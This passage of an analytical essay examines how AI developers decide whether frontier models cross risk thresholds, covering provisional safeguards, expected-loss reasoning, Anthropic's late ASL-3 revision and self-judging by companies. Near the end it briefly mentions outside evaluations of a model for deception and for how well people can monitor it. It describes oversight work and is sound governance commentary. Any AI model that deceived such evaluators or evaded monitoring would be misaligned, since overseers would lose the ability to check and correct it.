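OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and release. With safeguards at each stage, the company depends less on a single threshold verdict, though someone still has to decide whether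 a model may move to the next stage.

### What the companies published

The table covers the announcements and frameworks behind each verdict.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | "Moderate" extra computing, no figure for harm | None | About 20% extra computing for monitoring, and a general definition of severe harm |
| Limits for the verdict | In words | In words | In words |
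| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Outcome | Safeguards stayed, with no final verdict by May 2026 | Cleared | Crossed, after 25 days |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This is the closest thing here to an entry in a loss table, and it is enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a month of provisional safeguards costs OpenAI $100 million, an invented figure, and severe harm means $200 billion of damage. If there is a 50% probability that Astra has crossed the threshold, the safeguards would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of severe harm from a model over the threshold by at least 0.1 percentage points. People can debate whether that reduction is plausible much more easily than they can debate "cannot rule out", which could describe a probability of 2% or 80%.

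### Do provisional safeguards ever end?

One criticism of provisional measures is that they become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The three cases give this some support. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 became the standard for a class of models, and Astra was found to need the restrictions OpenAI had placed on it. No developer in either case tested a model, found it below the threshold and removed the safeguards.

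For a product line that keeps improving, this may not be a mistake. Suppose the model at 42% has a successor six months later that scores 48%. The successor's crossing probability is 34%, so the developer would apply the safeguards to it regardless of the conclusion about the earlier model. If both models share filters, keeping them on the older one wastes little. The waste is larger when the safeguards restrict researchers who still depend on the older model and have no say in the decision.

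Provisional safeguards should stay on until there is a verdict, and the verdict should have a deadline. If the safeguards lapse automatically on a set date instead, a developer that dislikes them need only wait. Anthropic's 2025 policy kept safeguards on by requiring proof before a model could be cleared, but it set no date by which Anthropic had to publish a verdict. With such a date, a vaccine researcher whose questions the filter blocks would at least know when to ask for the evidence.

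### The public case for action

Anthropic itself has made the second criticism. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it applied safeguards to models without being able to establish whether they had crossed one, and concluded that its internal uncertainty was a weak argument for others to act. A developer that applies safeguards to every doubtful model may never have a confirmed crossing to show others.

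The loss table counts only the consequences for one model, so it leaves out how a verdict affects other companies. If announcing a crossing would lead five other companies to add safeguards, an inconclusive verdict means losing that benefit, and further testing is worth more than estimated earlier.

But uncertain evidence makes a weak case only to an audience that wants proof. Suppose the crossing probability is 30% and a government accepts the loss ratio of 20. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 6 units, and requiring safeguards has an expected loss of 0.7. The developer can therefore make a strong case for safeguards without claiming to know that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have published a probability and a loss ratio alongside its doubts. Officials might still have dismissed them, especially if they suspected the company of wanting rules that would burden its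 rivals. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, which better statistics wouldn't have changed.

OpenAI's announcement in August shows that a company can at least publicise an unresolved question. OpenAI told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion, while the evidence was still preliminary. It is hard to know whether this made other developers more careful.

### Companies as their own judges

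In all three cases the company that would pay for the safeguards also judged whether the model needed them. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations on thresholds and safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's later halt but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules led by governments.

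A company can also change the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to cover fewer insiders. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against such people may well have been impractical. But when a company changes a standard days before the standard first applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

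A developer's verdict deserves more trust when it goes against the developer's commercial interest. OpenAI's finding on Astra did so by bringing delay, extra cost and unwelcome attention, and Anthropic's decision to guard Opus 4 also went against its interest. Anthropic's clearance of Opus 4.6 saved it work and depended on judgements that it called subjective, so an independent check would have added most there. The same applies to any future decision to remove provisional safeguards. Because few qualified outside evaluators are available, it would make sense for them to review clearances first.

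Outside testing has begun, but much of it doesn't establish whether a model could attack well-defended systems. Astra's system card, for example, includes evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and an AISI evaluation of how well people can monitor the model. These evaluations help in judging the safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. To check a verdict like the one on Opus 4.6, such an institution would need the test results, the limits the company set before testing, and access to the model without its safeguards.
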